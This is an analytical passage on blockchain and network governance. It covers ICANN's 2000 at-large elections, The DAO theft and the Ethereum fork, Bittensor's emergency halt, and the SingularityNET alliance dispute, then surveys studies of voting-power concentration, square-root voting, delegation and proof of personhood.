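Bitcoin provides less privacy than the cypherpunks wanted. Dai's users were to be untraceable, but Nakamoto conceded that a public record of payments allows outsiders to link some of them. If Alice pays with coins from two of her addresses at once, everybody can see that both addresses belong to the same person. Anyone who then learns who owns one of them may also discover her other payments. Nakamoto advised using a new key for every payment, which reduces the problem without removing it.

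Ford's scheme for voters and Hanson's for citizens also did not carry over to blockchain intact, because both assume that an organisation knows who its members are. Ethereum's white paper described a "decentralized autonomous community" in which all members have an equal say, but it left the members to make sure that nobody joined twice. The alternative was an organisation in which decisions require two thirds of the shares. That version needs no proof of identity, because a person who splits 100 shares among 100 accounts still has 100 votes, but it lets anyone with enough money buy a majority.

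## Case histories of control handed to a network

Dai, Ford and Hanson could leave awkward questions open because nobody yet depended on their designs. An organisation with users and money must decide who may propose a change, who votes on it, who can stop the system in an emergency, and who bears the loss when something fails. Four organisations have had to answer these questions in public: ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses; The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum; Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work in tokens; and SingularityNET, which joined two other projects in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in 2024.

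These cases show who actually acted when it mattered, which founding documents often leave vague. They don't show how often such arrangements fail, because they are well known mostly for a theft or a quarrel, and a network that made sensible decisions for ten years would have attracted less attention. None of them can be compared with a similar organisation that was run centrally, and companies with ordinary boards are also robbed. The stakes were money and board seats, not an AI capable of serious harm.

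### ICANN's worldwide election, 2000 to 2002

Computers everywhere need to agree on where a web address leads. US government contractors used to maintain the names and numbers that make this possible. In 1998 a new non-profit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, began to take over. According to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-line, Direct Elections*, the government planned to balance two groups on the board, with nine seats for technical and commercial organisations and nine for individual users. People disagreed from the start about how the users would choose their nine. In November 1999 the board favoured an indirect system, in which users would elect a council that would pick the directors. After strong protests at a meeting in Cairo in March 2000, the board agreed to direct elections, but for only five seats.

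ICANN had to deal with the Sybil problem that Ford's scheme leaves open, so it checked applicants' addresses by post. Anyone with an email address and a postal address could apply for free. ICANN then mailed the applicant a PIN, which the applicant had to enter online to become a voting member. This made false identities slower and more troublesome to create than Dai's keys, though it didn't prove that each member was a separate person.

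The organisers had hoped for 5,000 to 10,000 members, but ICANN (2000) received more than 158,000 applications by the 31 July deadline. It conceded that many other people had failed to register because its system could not keep up. About half of the applicants completed the second step. In the first ten days of October, 34,035 of the 76,502 members (44%) voted. The company that ran the ballot said it usually saw turnout of 13 to 18% in elections of this type.

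| Region | Members | Votes | Turnout | Who nominated the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia/Australia/Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46% | ICANN's committee |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48% | Members |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32% | Members |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39% | ICANN's committee |
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40% | ICANN's committee |

A nominating committee put 18 candidates on the ballot. Another 161 people nominated themselves for a place, and each needed endorsements from 2% of the members in their region, or from 20 members if that was more, from at least two countries. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) gives thresholds of 471 endorsements in Europe but only 20 in Africa, which was about 6% of the members there. Two candidates who reached the ballot this way, without the committee's approval, won. One was Karl Auerbach,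 who won in North America after five rounds of counting in which the weakest candidates were eliminated and their votes transferred.

Each region elected one director, so an African vote had about 136 times the weight of one from Asia and the Pacific. The committee that designed the election accepted this because a single worldwide ballot would probably have left Africa and Latin America without a director. It expected later elections for the remaining seats, perhaps with one worldwide electorate, to restore some balance, but ICANN never held them.

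In a statement that ICANN published, Chuck Costello of the Carter Center reported no identifiable pattern of manipulation in the election, though he had done only limited monitoring. But in his full report he concluded that weaknesses in registration made it virtually impossible to assess the integrity of the voters' list, and that the system relied largely on good faith. Costello had also sat on the committee that designed the election, so he was not a wholly detached judge. He advised treating the election as an experiment and learning from it.

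ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, wanted to end the experiment. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), he called elections by "a self-selected pool of unknown voters" fatally flawed. He argued that fears of fraud and capture were reasonable because there was no global electoral roll and no consistent way to verify voters' identities. The argument over elections had used up much of ICANN's small budget and dominated its agenda for three years. He also thought governments, for all their faults, had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand volunteers did.

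Lynn was right that nobody could verify the electorate, and this would have mattered more if the seats had become more valuable. But the monitors had found no fraud. Lynn was also comparing the voters with governments, and he had proposed that governments nominate five members of the new board. In the end, governments did not replace the voters. Under the December 2002 bylaws in ICANN's *Governance Documents*, a nominating committee picks eight of the fifteen voting directors, technical and commercial bodies pick six, and the president has the last seat. The bylaws bar government officials from serving as directors. The committee that took the voters' place had no obvious claim to represent the world's internet users either.

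The board made this change by itself when it met in Accra on 14 March 2002 and declined to hold further global elections. ICANN's *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002) records the board's concern about an "easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". Auerbach, who took part by telephone, complained in *Diary* (2002) that the public had not seen the resolutions before the meeting and that most had reached the directors only a few hours before it. The elected directors held five of nineteen seats, so they could not have saved the elections even by voting together.

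Lynn expected the new structure to make ICANN faster and more effective, while critics quoted in CRN's *Internet Regulatory Body Adopts Governance Changes* thought its purpose was to remove dissenting directors. Both may be true, since dissenters slow a board down. ICANN's *Appendix B to Minutes of Board Meeting* (2002) allowed the elected directors to stay until the new board took office in 2003. Users got an advisory committee, and the board selected its first ten members.

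The members lost their vote, though nobody lost money, and they had little recourse. People harmed by a decision could ask for a review, but the board did not have to follow the reviewers' recommendation. They also could not leave and take the system with them. Anyone can copy a list of internet names, but the copy is of little use while everyone else's computers use the original.

### The DAO and the fork that reversed a theft

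No board could change The DAO's rules, so it seemed to solve the problem ICANN's members had faced. Investors bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted in proportion to their tokens on which projects the fund should pay for. By June 2016 the fund held about $150 million.

The flaw was in the code that let investors withdraw. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this code to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands over the money and only then updates the account.

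1. The investor's own program asks to withdraw, and the fund's contract checks that the balance is 10.
2. The contract sends 10 ether, which activates the investor's program.
3. Before the contract can reduce the balance to 0, the program asks again. The contract checks, still finds 10 and sends another 10.
4. After twenty rounds, the investor has 200 ether from a balance of 10.

On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to take ether worth about $60 million according to Fortune, or $50 million according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Ethereum's Hard Fork Will Cause Problems in the Coming Year*. The price of ether was changing quickly, which may explain the difference. All the ether in existence was worth about $1.5 billion, so the attacker held around 4% of it.

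The investors could not stop the theft, because the contract gave nobody the power to freeze the fund. But its rules also required the stolen ether to stay in an offshoot of the fund, a "child DAO", for a fixed period before anybody could withdraw it. This left several weeks to find a remedy outside the contract, and the decision passed from The DAO's investors to the people who ran Ethereum itself.

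Their first plan was a "soft fork", in which miners would refuse to process transactions that moved the stolen ether. Miners mostly work in pools, which combine their computing power and share the reward, and some pools held a vote on the plan. In the forum discussion *DAO soft fork voting on Ethpool & Ethermine* (2016), dr_pra announced that both pools would adopt the soft fork. Another user worked out that members with 19% of Ethpool's computing power had voted for the fork and 6% against, while 75% had not voted. Ethpool still planned to use all of its computing power to support the fork. The abstainers may have been content with either result, but the vote shows how a majority of a small minority can direct everyone's resources. The soft fork never took place, because it would have exposed the network to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms computers with useless work.

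The second plan was to change the record. Wilcke (2016) set out the procedure in *To fork or not to fork*, written for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit body that funded much of Ethereum's development. At block 1,920,000, new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single entity could make this decision, so a vote would determine whether Geth, the Foundation's own software, adopted the fork by default.

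Holders of ether had one vote per coin. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that the result was 87.28% in favour. Kathleen Breitman, writing in Bitcoin Magazine, pointed out that the vote closed within 24 hours and that only a small percentage of ether holders took part. The Foundation publicised it through a blog post, Twitter and Reddit. Several people at the Foundation also owned DAO tokens, so they stood to recover money. Breitman was an executive of Tezos, a rival blockchain with a built-in voting system, and had an interest in making Ethereum's improvised vote look bad, but her points about timing and turnout are fair. She objected that the system depended on the Foundation's good faith, though she did not accuse it of acting in bad faith.

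The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether, that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new chain, and that investors had already received about 4.5 million ether. The 12 million included ether that friendly programmers had moved to safety using the same method as the thief.

Nakamoto relied on honest participants to reject any block that took other people's coins. In July 2016 most Ethereum participants accepted such a block, having installed software that treated this one transfer as valid although the account that lost the ether had not signed it. The protection therefore lasts only as long as the people who run the software want to keep it, a limitation it shares with constitutions.

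Users could reject the fork by choosing an option when they started the same software, and some miners, developers and investors continued the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the theft was never reversed. Ethereum Classic (2016) justified this in a "declaration of independence", which described the original chain as free from censorship, fraud and third-party interference. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, committed the Foundation's resources to the new chain but said that the Foundation had never opposed other uses of the code.

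The investors got their ether back on the new chain, but the attacker kept it on the old one. The split also created a risk for people who had never used The DAO, because their ether now existed on both chains. If Alice paid Bob 3 ether on the new chain, someone could copy her signed message to the old chain, where it was also valid, and she would pay him another 3 ether there.

The Foundation had a great deal of power. It wrote the software, selected the polling tool and set the timetable, and many users probably accept whatever an update does by default. But the Foundation could not make anyone install the update, and the minority left with a complete working copy. ICANN's members had no such option, although their election had been far more careful, with months of preparation and a published electoral system.

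### Bittensor and the thirty-five minutes

Bittensor, which started in 2021, pays people in its token, TAO, for running AI models and similar services. It consists of "subnets", each devoted to one kind of work. "Miners" in a subnet do the work, and "validators" score it. Whoever can influence the scores can influence who gets paid, so the network needs a rule for combining scores from validators who don't trust each other.

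The rule weights each validator by stake, which means the tokens that it and its backers have committed. For every miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake have met or exceeded. Any score above that counts only up to that level. Suppose that three validators score the same miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score given | Score counted |
|---|---|---|---|
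| A | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 35% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 25% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

B and C together hold 60% of the stake and both gave at least 0.3, but only C went higher, so the limit is 0.3. If *S<sub>i</sub>* is the stake of validator *i*, *W<sub>i</sub>* its score and *L* the limit, the miner's total is

Σ *S<sub>i</sub>* × min(*W<sub>i</sub>*, *L*) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26.

Without the limit it would have been 0.41. C may have been trying to enrich a friend, and the rule prevented most of that. But C may also have been the only validator to notice that the miner's work was excellent, and the rule has the same effect in both cases. Validators also earn more when they agree with the consensus, which tempts them to copy each other's scores instead of testing the work. They share the decision, but their influence depends on the money they have staked rather than on membership.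 If C held 55% of the stake, the limit would rise to 0.9 and C's opinion would prevail.

Changes to the network's software went through a different procedure. In 2024 three people from the Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, could propose them, and a "senate" of the largest validators voted on the proposals. Thousands of people could own stake or offer AI services, but only the Foundation ran the computers that recorded transactions by adding blocks to the chain.

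On 2 July 2024, an attacker stole about 32,000 TAO, worth some $8 million, from users of Bittensor. Weeks earlier, somebody had uploaded a doctored version of Bittensor's software to the public library from which programmers normally download it. When users of that version moved or staked their tokens, it sent their keys to the attacker. The Foundation noticed the unusual transfers and, about thirty-five minutes after the first one, had put its machines behind a firewall and switched the chain to a "safe mode", in which it kept producing blocks but processed no transactions.

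Nobody voted on this, and holding the senate's ballot first would have given the thief time to empty many more accounts. The people whose keys had leaked bore the direct loss. Everybody else had to wait, because the safe mode stopped honest payments along with the thief's, and those who disliked the decision could not move their tokens elsewhere. The episode also shows that a single organisation could have stopped the network for a worse reason, or under orders from a government, since it was, in Lessig's terms, a company that the authorities could find.

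In February 2025 Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then the 64 largest validators had decided the shares. The new system gave each subnet its own token, which people buy with TAO, and allocated larger shares to subnets whose tokens had higher prices. Later that year, the developers replaced price with the net flow of money into each subnet. This approach gave ordinary holders more influence and, like Hanson's futarchy, relied on markets. But futarchy pays traders according to a later measure of welfare, whereas buyers of subnet tokens gain if other people want to buy them afterwards. Neither change concerned the power used in July 2024, which came from running the machines that produce the blocks.

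### SingularityNET and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

SingularityNET avoided one of Bittensor's weaknesses by starting on Ethereum, where its founders did not control the blocks. Their power came from their tokens. Goertzel admitted in 2017 that the founders' holdings would make the network "more of a dictatorship" at first. When votes are proportional to tokens, a project that keeps a large share of the tokens for its founders and treasury starts with a few people in charge. The founders lose that control only as they sell or give away tokens, or adopt a rule that limits their votes.

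The largest decision came seven years later. On 27 March 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai (a project for software agents) and Ocean Protocol, the data marketplace that McConaghy co-founded, announced a plan to merge their tokens. The projects' leaders had negotiated the terms and fixed the exchange rates in advance. Each SingularityNET token would become 0.43335 of the common token, so a holder of 1,000 would receive about 433. SingularityNET's token holders approved the plan in April, and the merger began in July.

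The holders could accept or reject this package but couldn't amend it, so someone who thought 0.43335 too low but liked the alliance had no way to express that in the vote. Holders who opposed the merger could refuse to exchange their tokens, but this was a much weaker option than the one Ethereum's minority had. Ethereum Classic kept a complete working network, whereas a person with unexchanged tokens was left with the old currency of a project whose leaders had moved to a new one.

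The merger combined the tokens, but each project kept its own foundation and treasury, which led to a dispute in 2025. On 9 October Ocean Protocol's foundation withdrew its directors and left the alliance. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean's side of exchanging about 661 million Ocean tokens, meant for community rewards, for some 286 million of the common token and selling many of them. Ocean rejected the accusation. A large sale lowers the price for everyone who holds the common token, including SingularityNET's members, who had voted for the merger but had no say over Ocean's treasury. About 270 million Ocean tokens had never been exchanged, so Ocean still had a separate currency to return to.

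The ledger clearly recorded which accounts had moved which tokens. The parties disagreed about who was entitled to move them and what Ocean had promised. No smart contract could settle that disagreement, and Szabo had kept a role for courts and arbitrators in disputes of this kind.

The alliance's technical plans have continued without Ocean. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel writes that SingularityNET's platform lets his team run its AI system, Hyperon, on machines around the world without a central owner or controller. He describes a more sophisticated blockchain, ASI:chain, as coming soon, and promises a technique that would make decentralised AI networks hard for adversaries to fork. This would protect against anyone who wants to copy a powerful AI and remove its safeguards. But dissenting members may also want to fork the network. If the technique cannot distinguish them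 from adversaries, members who lose a vote will be in much the same position as ICANN's.

### Emergency powers and who holds them

Intervening in any of these systems required control that most members did not have. ICANN's directors controlled the bylaws, the Ethereum Foundation maintained the main software, and the Opentensor Foundation ran Bittensor's block-producing machines. SingularityNET's alliance had no comparable power over Ocean's treasury, so it could not stop the disputed transfers, whether or not they were legitimate. A network without a central authority avoids abuse by one, but it also has nobody who can intervene when something goes wrong.

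The need to act quickly makes the problem worse. The Opentensor Foundation needed only thirty-five minutes to halt Bittensor because it asked nobody. Ethereum took thirty-three days, in which thousands of people could argue, vote and choose their software. This gave its decision a legitimacy that Bittensor's halt lacked, but Ethereum had that time only because the stolen ether was stuck in the child DAO. If the thief had been able to sell it immediately, the fork would have had to take ether from whoever had bought it, and far fewer people would presumably have supported that. Ethereum's experience is therefore weak evidence that a large community can handle an emergency, since most of the risk was on hold while the community decided.

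A delay can be part of the design, however. A fund might hold every withdrawal above a certain size for two weeks, which would give its members time to object but would also slow large honest withdrawals. The emergency power could also be made narrower. Szabo's secret sharing could divide a stop key among five unconnected parties, so that halting the system would take any three of them rather than a single foundation. The halt could end after three days unless a wider vote renewed it.

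A stop key shared among five holders would have suited Bittensor in July 2024, provided that three of them could be reached within half an hour. It would not have helped ICANN's voters, because the directors could abolish the elections just by changing the rules. The key holders would face the same temptation if they could also choose their successors, so somebody else would need to have that power.

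## How concentrated power is in blockchain governance

In most blockchain projects, token holders govern by voting, usually with one vote per token. How widely control is spread depends on how many people own tokens and how many of them vote. Anyone can study this because the records of ownership and votes are public, but those records list accounts rather than people.

### Four measures and an example

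Researchers mostly use four measures:

- *Share of the largest holders*: the percentage of all votes that belongs to the top one, three or ten.
- *Turnout*: the percentage of possible votes that people cast.
- *Gini coefficient*: a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to almost 1, when one holder has everything.
- *Nakamoto coefficient*: the smallest number of parties that together hold a majority.

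Suppose that a project has 100 tokens. Three holders have 40, 15 and 10, and 35 people have one each. If everyone votes, the two largest holders have a majority with 55%, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. For the Gini coefficient, *How Decentralized is the Governance of Blockchain-based Finance* (2021) sorts the *n* holdings from the smallest, *x*<sub>1</sub>, to the largest, *x<sub>n</sub>*, and calculates

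*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1)*x<sub>i</sub>* / (*n* Σ *x<sub>i</sub>*).

In the example this comes to 0.59.

Now suppose the small holders vote only a tenth of their tokens. That leaves 68.5 votes, and the largest holder has 58% of them, enough to decide alone. Ownership hasn't changed, so its Gini coefficient is still 0.59, but the Nakamoto coefficient of the votes cast has fallen to 1.

The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to control because it depends heavily on the number of tiny accounts. In January 2023 the token exchange Uniswap had 27,805 accounts with the right to vote and a Gini coefficient of 0.999, and 11 of those accounts were enough for a majority of the votes. Strike, a smaller project, looked much more equal at 0.667, but one of its four voting accounts held a majority by itself. Both sets of figures come from *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues,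 2023).

### Votes in DAOs

*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) is an early detailed study of three DAOs on Ethereum: Uniswap, the lending service Compound, and ENS, which registers names for Ethereum accounts. It covers their records from November 2019 to 1 March 2022. In all three, holders must assign their tokens to a delegate, or to themselves, before anyone can vote with them. The average vote at Compound or Uniswap used less than 10% of all tokens. This turnout is much lower than the roughly 70% among shareholders of US companies, the ordinary firms that DAOs are supposed to improve on.

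Feichtinger and colleagues extended the work to 21 DAOs. Fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the voting power in 17 of them, and three or fewer did in 12. Their count excludes smart contracts and exchange accounts because these normally cannot vote. The exclusion has a large effect for ENS, where a single contract held about 61% of all tokens for release over several years.

Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, analysed five DAOs up to June 2025, including the original three. The number of delegates needed for a majority changed as follows:

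| DAO | March 2022, Fritsch and colleagues | January 2023, Feichtinger and colleagues | June 2025, Messias and Ide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| ENS | 18 | 19 | 1 |

Power at Compound and Uniswap has become slightly less concentrated. The collapse at ENS is probably due at least partly to how voting power is counted. ENS has allowed tokens from its own treasury to register for voting, and one account with a large block of them would outweigh everyone else.

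The ENS detail comes from the best recent survey, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which covers 48 active DAOs with large treasuries as they stood on 1 September 2025. The ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of them. In 36 of the DAOs, holders must register before they can vote, and on average they had registered only 21% of the tokens outside the treasury and other restricted accounts, which limits turnout before any vote is called. The sample is skewed towards rich projects, and power may well be more concentrated in small ones, since the lowest coefficients in the 2023 data mostly belong to DAOs with few holders.

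Voting records show a similar concentration of power. The review *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. Insiders are often among these large voters. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) found that in about a fifth of DAOs, the project's own contributors had decided at least one proposal by themselves.

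### Accounts, owners and blocs

An exchange's account can make ownership look more concentrated than it is, because the tokens in it belong to many customers. On average, exchanges hold over 10% of the tradable and other unrestricted tokens in the 48 DAOs. Whether to count an exchange as one party depends on whether it votes. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. But Lido, a service that pools Ethereum deposits, does not require holders to register before voting. Binance holds the most Lido tokens, and Pahari and colleagues say that it could guarantee the result of a vote there.

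Project treasuries cause a similar problem. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared Uniswap's token with LINK, the token of a network that supplies data to smart contracts, over the same 90 days in the spring of 2026. Uniswap's ownership at first looked about six times as concentrated, but the gap came from how much of its own supply each project held.

Accounts can also hide concentration. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, point out that somebody with 51% of the tokens can scatter them over many accounts and appear to be a crowd. Separate people may also want the same things and vote together. The authors therefore proposed a measure called voting-bloc entropy, which groups voters by their preferences over a series of votes. In its simplest form, if the largest bloc has a share *p* of the tokens, the entropy is

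−log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

Lower values mean more concentration. In the example, the value is 1.32 when the largest holder is counted alone. If the second-largest holder always votes the same way, the two together hold 55% and the value falls to 0.86.

Austgen and colleagues defined voting-bloc entropy and proved theorems about it. A follow-up paper, *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), measured it in 34 DAOs by sorting each DAO's voters into three blocs, based on how they had voted on ten proposals at a time. The average entropy was 0.99 at Optimism, 0.74 at Uniswap and 0.54 at Aave, which corresponds to a largest bloc of roughly 50%, 60% and 69%. Average turnout was 20%, 10% and 0.7%, respectively.

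These numbers need careful interpretation because agreement does not prove control. If ten proposals in a row fix obvious faults, independent voters will look like one bloc. Fábrega and colleagues accept this and suggest giving less weight to proposals that nearly everybody supports.

Even an accurate vote count could overstate how much voters control. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, a second paper on the same 48 DAOs, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) report that 13 accept proposals only from approved accounts. Half vote outside the blockchain and trust somebody to carry out the result, and many give a person or committee a veto. These powers protect the treasury against a hostile buyer of tokens, but they also let a few people control what is voted on or whether the result takes effect.

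### Stake in an AI network

There are fewer measurements of AI token networks. The main one is of Bittensor, where validators have influence in proportion to their stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) used daily records of 121,567 accounts in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could form a majority.

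The 90% figure probably exaggerates the concentration of power, because it includes miners, who have no say in the scores. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet, which is still a lot. Lui and Sun also seem to have counted every account that had ever taken part, since some of their subnets have more than 10,000 accounts, whereas *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) gives a limit of 256 participants per subnet. Including thousands of departed accounts with little stake would make the top 1% a larger group with a larger share of the stake. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have an interest in the findings, though their data are public.

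The results on pay may matter more. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.80 and 0.95. Among miners, reward had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake, but only 0.10 to 0.30 with the score for their work. The network is supposed to pay for good AI, but it was mostly paying people for holding tokens, and those payments gave them more tokens. However, subnets that were older or had more participants were less concentrated.

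All of this predates Bittensor's new rules of February 2025, which Lui and Sun expected to affect concentration substantially. By March 2026 the network had 128 subnets and its tokens were worth $3.4 billion in total, so a repeat of the study is overdue.

The 48 DAOs in the 2026 survey include Botto, an art project whose token holders vote on AI-generated pictures. Its holders had registered about 40% of the unrestricted tokens, roughly twice the average. Choosing pictures may attract more voters than adjusting interest rates does, though one project is little evidence for this.

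### Mining and staking pools

In Bitcoin, the votes that matter are cast with computing power, and mining pools control most of it. *Így bukik meg a Bitcoin legfontosabb ígérete a számok tükrében* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, puts the largest pool, Foundry, at about 30% and the next, AntPool, at 18 to 19%. A majority takes at least three pools, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) gives slightly lower figures for November 2025, with 43% for the top two pools and over 65% for the top four, but the coefficient is the same.

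Bitcoin mining has become more concentrated since 2017. In May of that year the six largest pools had less than 65% of it, according to Világgazdaság. *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* (2026) puts their share at 89.4% for 2022 and 2023, and Világgazdaság puts it at about 90% for December 2025. HackerNoon's *Bitcoin Mining’s Centralization Threat* cites a higher estimate for 2025, over 95%, by the independent analyst b10c. It adds that some small pools may work for larger ones while using their own names, so there may be fewer independent pools than the records show.

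By Nakamoto's formula, a pool with 40% of the computing power would have about a 50% chance of reversing a payment six blocks deep.

In 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with staking, in which participants deposit coins and help produce blocks in proportion to their deposits. Anyone with more than a third of the stake can stall the network, a lower threshold than usual, according to *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023). Lido had 23.4% of the stake in February 2026, according to *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026), so it could have passed that threshold with a partner holding another 10%.

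Whether Lido is one party is debatable. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023) notes that Lido spread its stake fairly evenly over 29 independent operators and is itself a DAO. Using many operators makes it less likely that one technical fault or dishonest engineer will bring down the whole stake. It protects less against a decision by Lido's own voters, the largest of whom is Binance.

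### Square-root voting

An obvious remedy is to give large holders less than one vote per token. Under square-root voting, also called quadratic voting, an account with *n* tokens has √*n* votes. The table shows the largest holder's share of the votes in the example under this and other rules.

| Rule | Everyone votes | Small holders vote a tenth of their tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 40% | 58% |
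| Square root of tokens | 13% | 38% |
| Square root, largest holding split into 40 accounts | 49% | 79% |
| Only earned tokens count | 8% | 15% |
| One vote per person | 3% | 15% |

At full turnout, square-root voting reduces the largest holder's 40 votes to 6.3, out of a total of 48.4. But if the holder splits the 40 tokens among 40 accounts, which is called a Sybil attack, each account has one vote and the total rises to about 82. The attacker then has 49% of the votes, more than the 40% under the ordinary rule, because the holders of 15 and 10 tokens still lose most of their votes. If they split their holdings too, the result is again one vote per token. Without a way to tell people apart, square-root voting therefore penalises only the large holders who don't split their tokens.

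Fábrega and colleagues reach the same conclusion for blocs in general. Several people who vote together keep more of their votes than one person with the same total, even if every account is genuine.

Lui and Sun's proposal for Bittensor has the same weakness. They would cap stakes at the 88th percentile, and they show on past data that a majority would then have required more accounts. But there was no cap at the time, so nobody had a reason to split a stake to avoid one. In the example, a cap of 10 tokens per account reduces the largest holder's share to 15%, but splitting the stake into four accounts of 10 tokens brings it back to 42%.

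### Delegation

Studies disagree about whether delegation concentrates power, largely because they compare it with different baselines. Fábrega and colleagues use a baseline that treats non-voters as one huge inactive bloc. On this view, delegation disperses power by breaking up that bloc, provided that no delegate becomes too large. In the example with low turnout, 31.5 tokens stay unused. If their owners split them equally between two new delegates, the largest holder's share of the votes drops from 58% to 40%. If they all choose the largest holder, its share rises to 71.5%.

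Pahari and colleagues compare delegated votes with direct ones and find that people tend to choose delegates who already have many votes. In a fifth of the DAOs, the top ten delegates had over 5 percentage points more of the voting power than the top ten direct voters. The gap was 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, but negligible in about 40% of the DAOs with delegation. Delegation spread power only at 0x, a trading project, which was also the only DAO that let an account divide its votes among several delegates.

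This suggests an easy improvement, although one case is not enough to show that the rule caused the difference. Messias and Ide blame the design of the websites where people choose a delegate. Tally, a popular one, lists the delegates with the most votes first by default. Their explanation is plausible, and a project could test it by showing half of its members the delegates in random order.

### Reputation

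Some projects award votes for work and forbid selling them. If the largest holder in the example had earned only 5 of its 40 tokens and bought the rest, while everyone else had earned all of theirs, counting only earned tokens would reduce its share of the vote to 8%. Opening more accounts would not help the holder, because earned votes cannot be moved between accounts.

In DXdao, which uses non-transferable votes, the largest voter held about 5% of the voting power. That is much lower than the other figures here, but DXdao is one organisation, and the people who join such a project may already care more about equality. Somebody also has to decide which work earns votes, and if existing members decide, they can reward their friends. Voters can still sell the private key to their account, although the buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy.

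A formula that only mixes reputation with wealth may do little to reduce concentration. *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization* (2025) starts from the result that when new coins are handed out in proportion to stake, each participant's expected future share equals their present one, so someone with 40% can expect to keep 40%. The paper extends this result by proving that no fixed weighting of a participant's type against accumulated stake corrects an initial imbalance. The theorem concerns rewards, but where tokens carry votes, rewards also add voting power.

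### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a check that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system, ideally without revealing who the person is. It would make square-root voting work as intended and would also allow one vote per person. With one vote per person, each of the 38 holders in the example would have under 3% of the vote, and 20 of them would be needed for a majority.

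The available evidence concerns ordinary identity checks, and it is discouraging. Only two of the 48 DAOs use them. Goldfinch, a lending project, lets anyone buy tokens but checks identities before voting, and holders had registered 0.43% of the tokens. Nexus Mutual, which offers a form of insurance, requires the check before anyone may own tokens, and holders had registered 72% of them. People apparently accept a check to get something they want, but seldom just to vote. About half of ICANN's applicants in 2000 also dropped out before completing a simple postal check. Both DAOs still weight votes by tokens, so neither tests one vote per person.

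A real person can also sell a vote. Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype of a "Dark DAO", a program that secretly pays people only if they vote as directed. Special hardware hides who has taken part. The same method can corrupt identity systems, because the owner of a valid credential can rent it out. In the example, the largest holder would need 19 other votes. A small holder whose vote probably won't change the result has little reason to refuse even a small payment.

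According to the paper, Dark DAOs were not a threat at the time, because power was so concentrated that a briber could make a deal with a few large holders instead. Large-scale bribery becomes worthwhile only after the other remedies for concentration have succeeded. Open markets for votes, such as Votium, already exist.

### Leaving and forking

Defenders of token voting reply that concentration matters less than it seems, because unhappy members can sell their tokens or fork the project. If a large holder abused the others, their departure would make that holder's own tokens worthless.

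This works when the holder has more to lose than to gain. Suppose each token in the example is worth $1 and the largest holder votes itself $10 from the treasury. If the price falls to $0.70 as people leave, the holder loses $12 on its 40 tokens, more than the $10 it took. But if the treasury contains $50, taking all of it pays more than the whole holding is worth. An attacker did this to Synthetify, a DAO, by acquiring enough votes to pass a proposal that handed over the treasury. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in 10 of which the attackers had bought their votes on the open market. A voter who buys just before a vote and sells just after it has little at stake in the project's future. Kitzler and colleagues found shifts in token ownership shortly before about 15% of 8,116 votes, though many of these may have been innocent.

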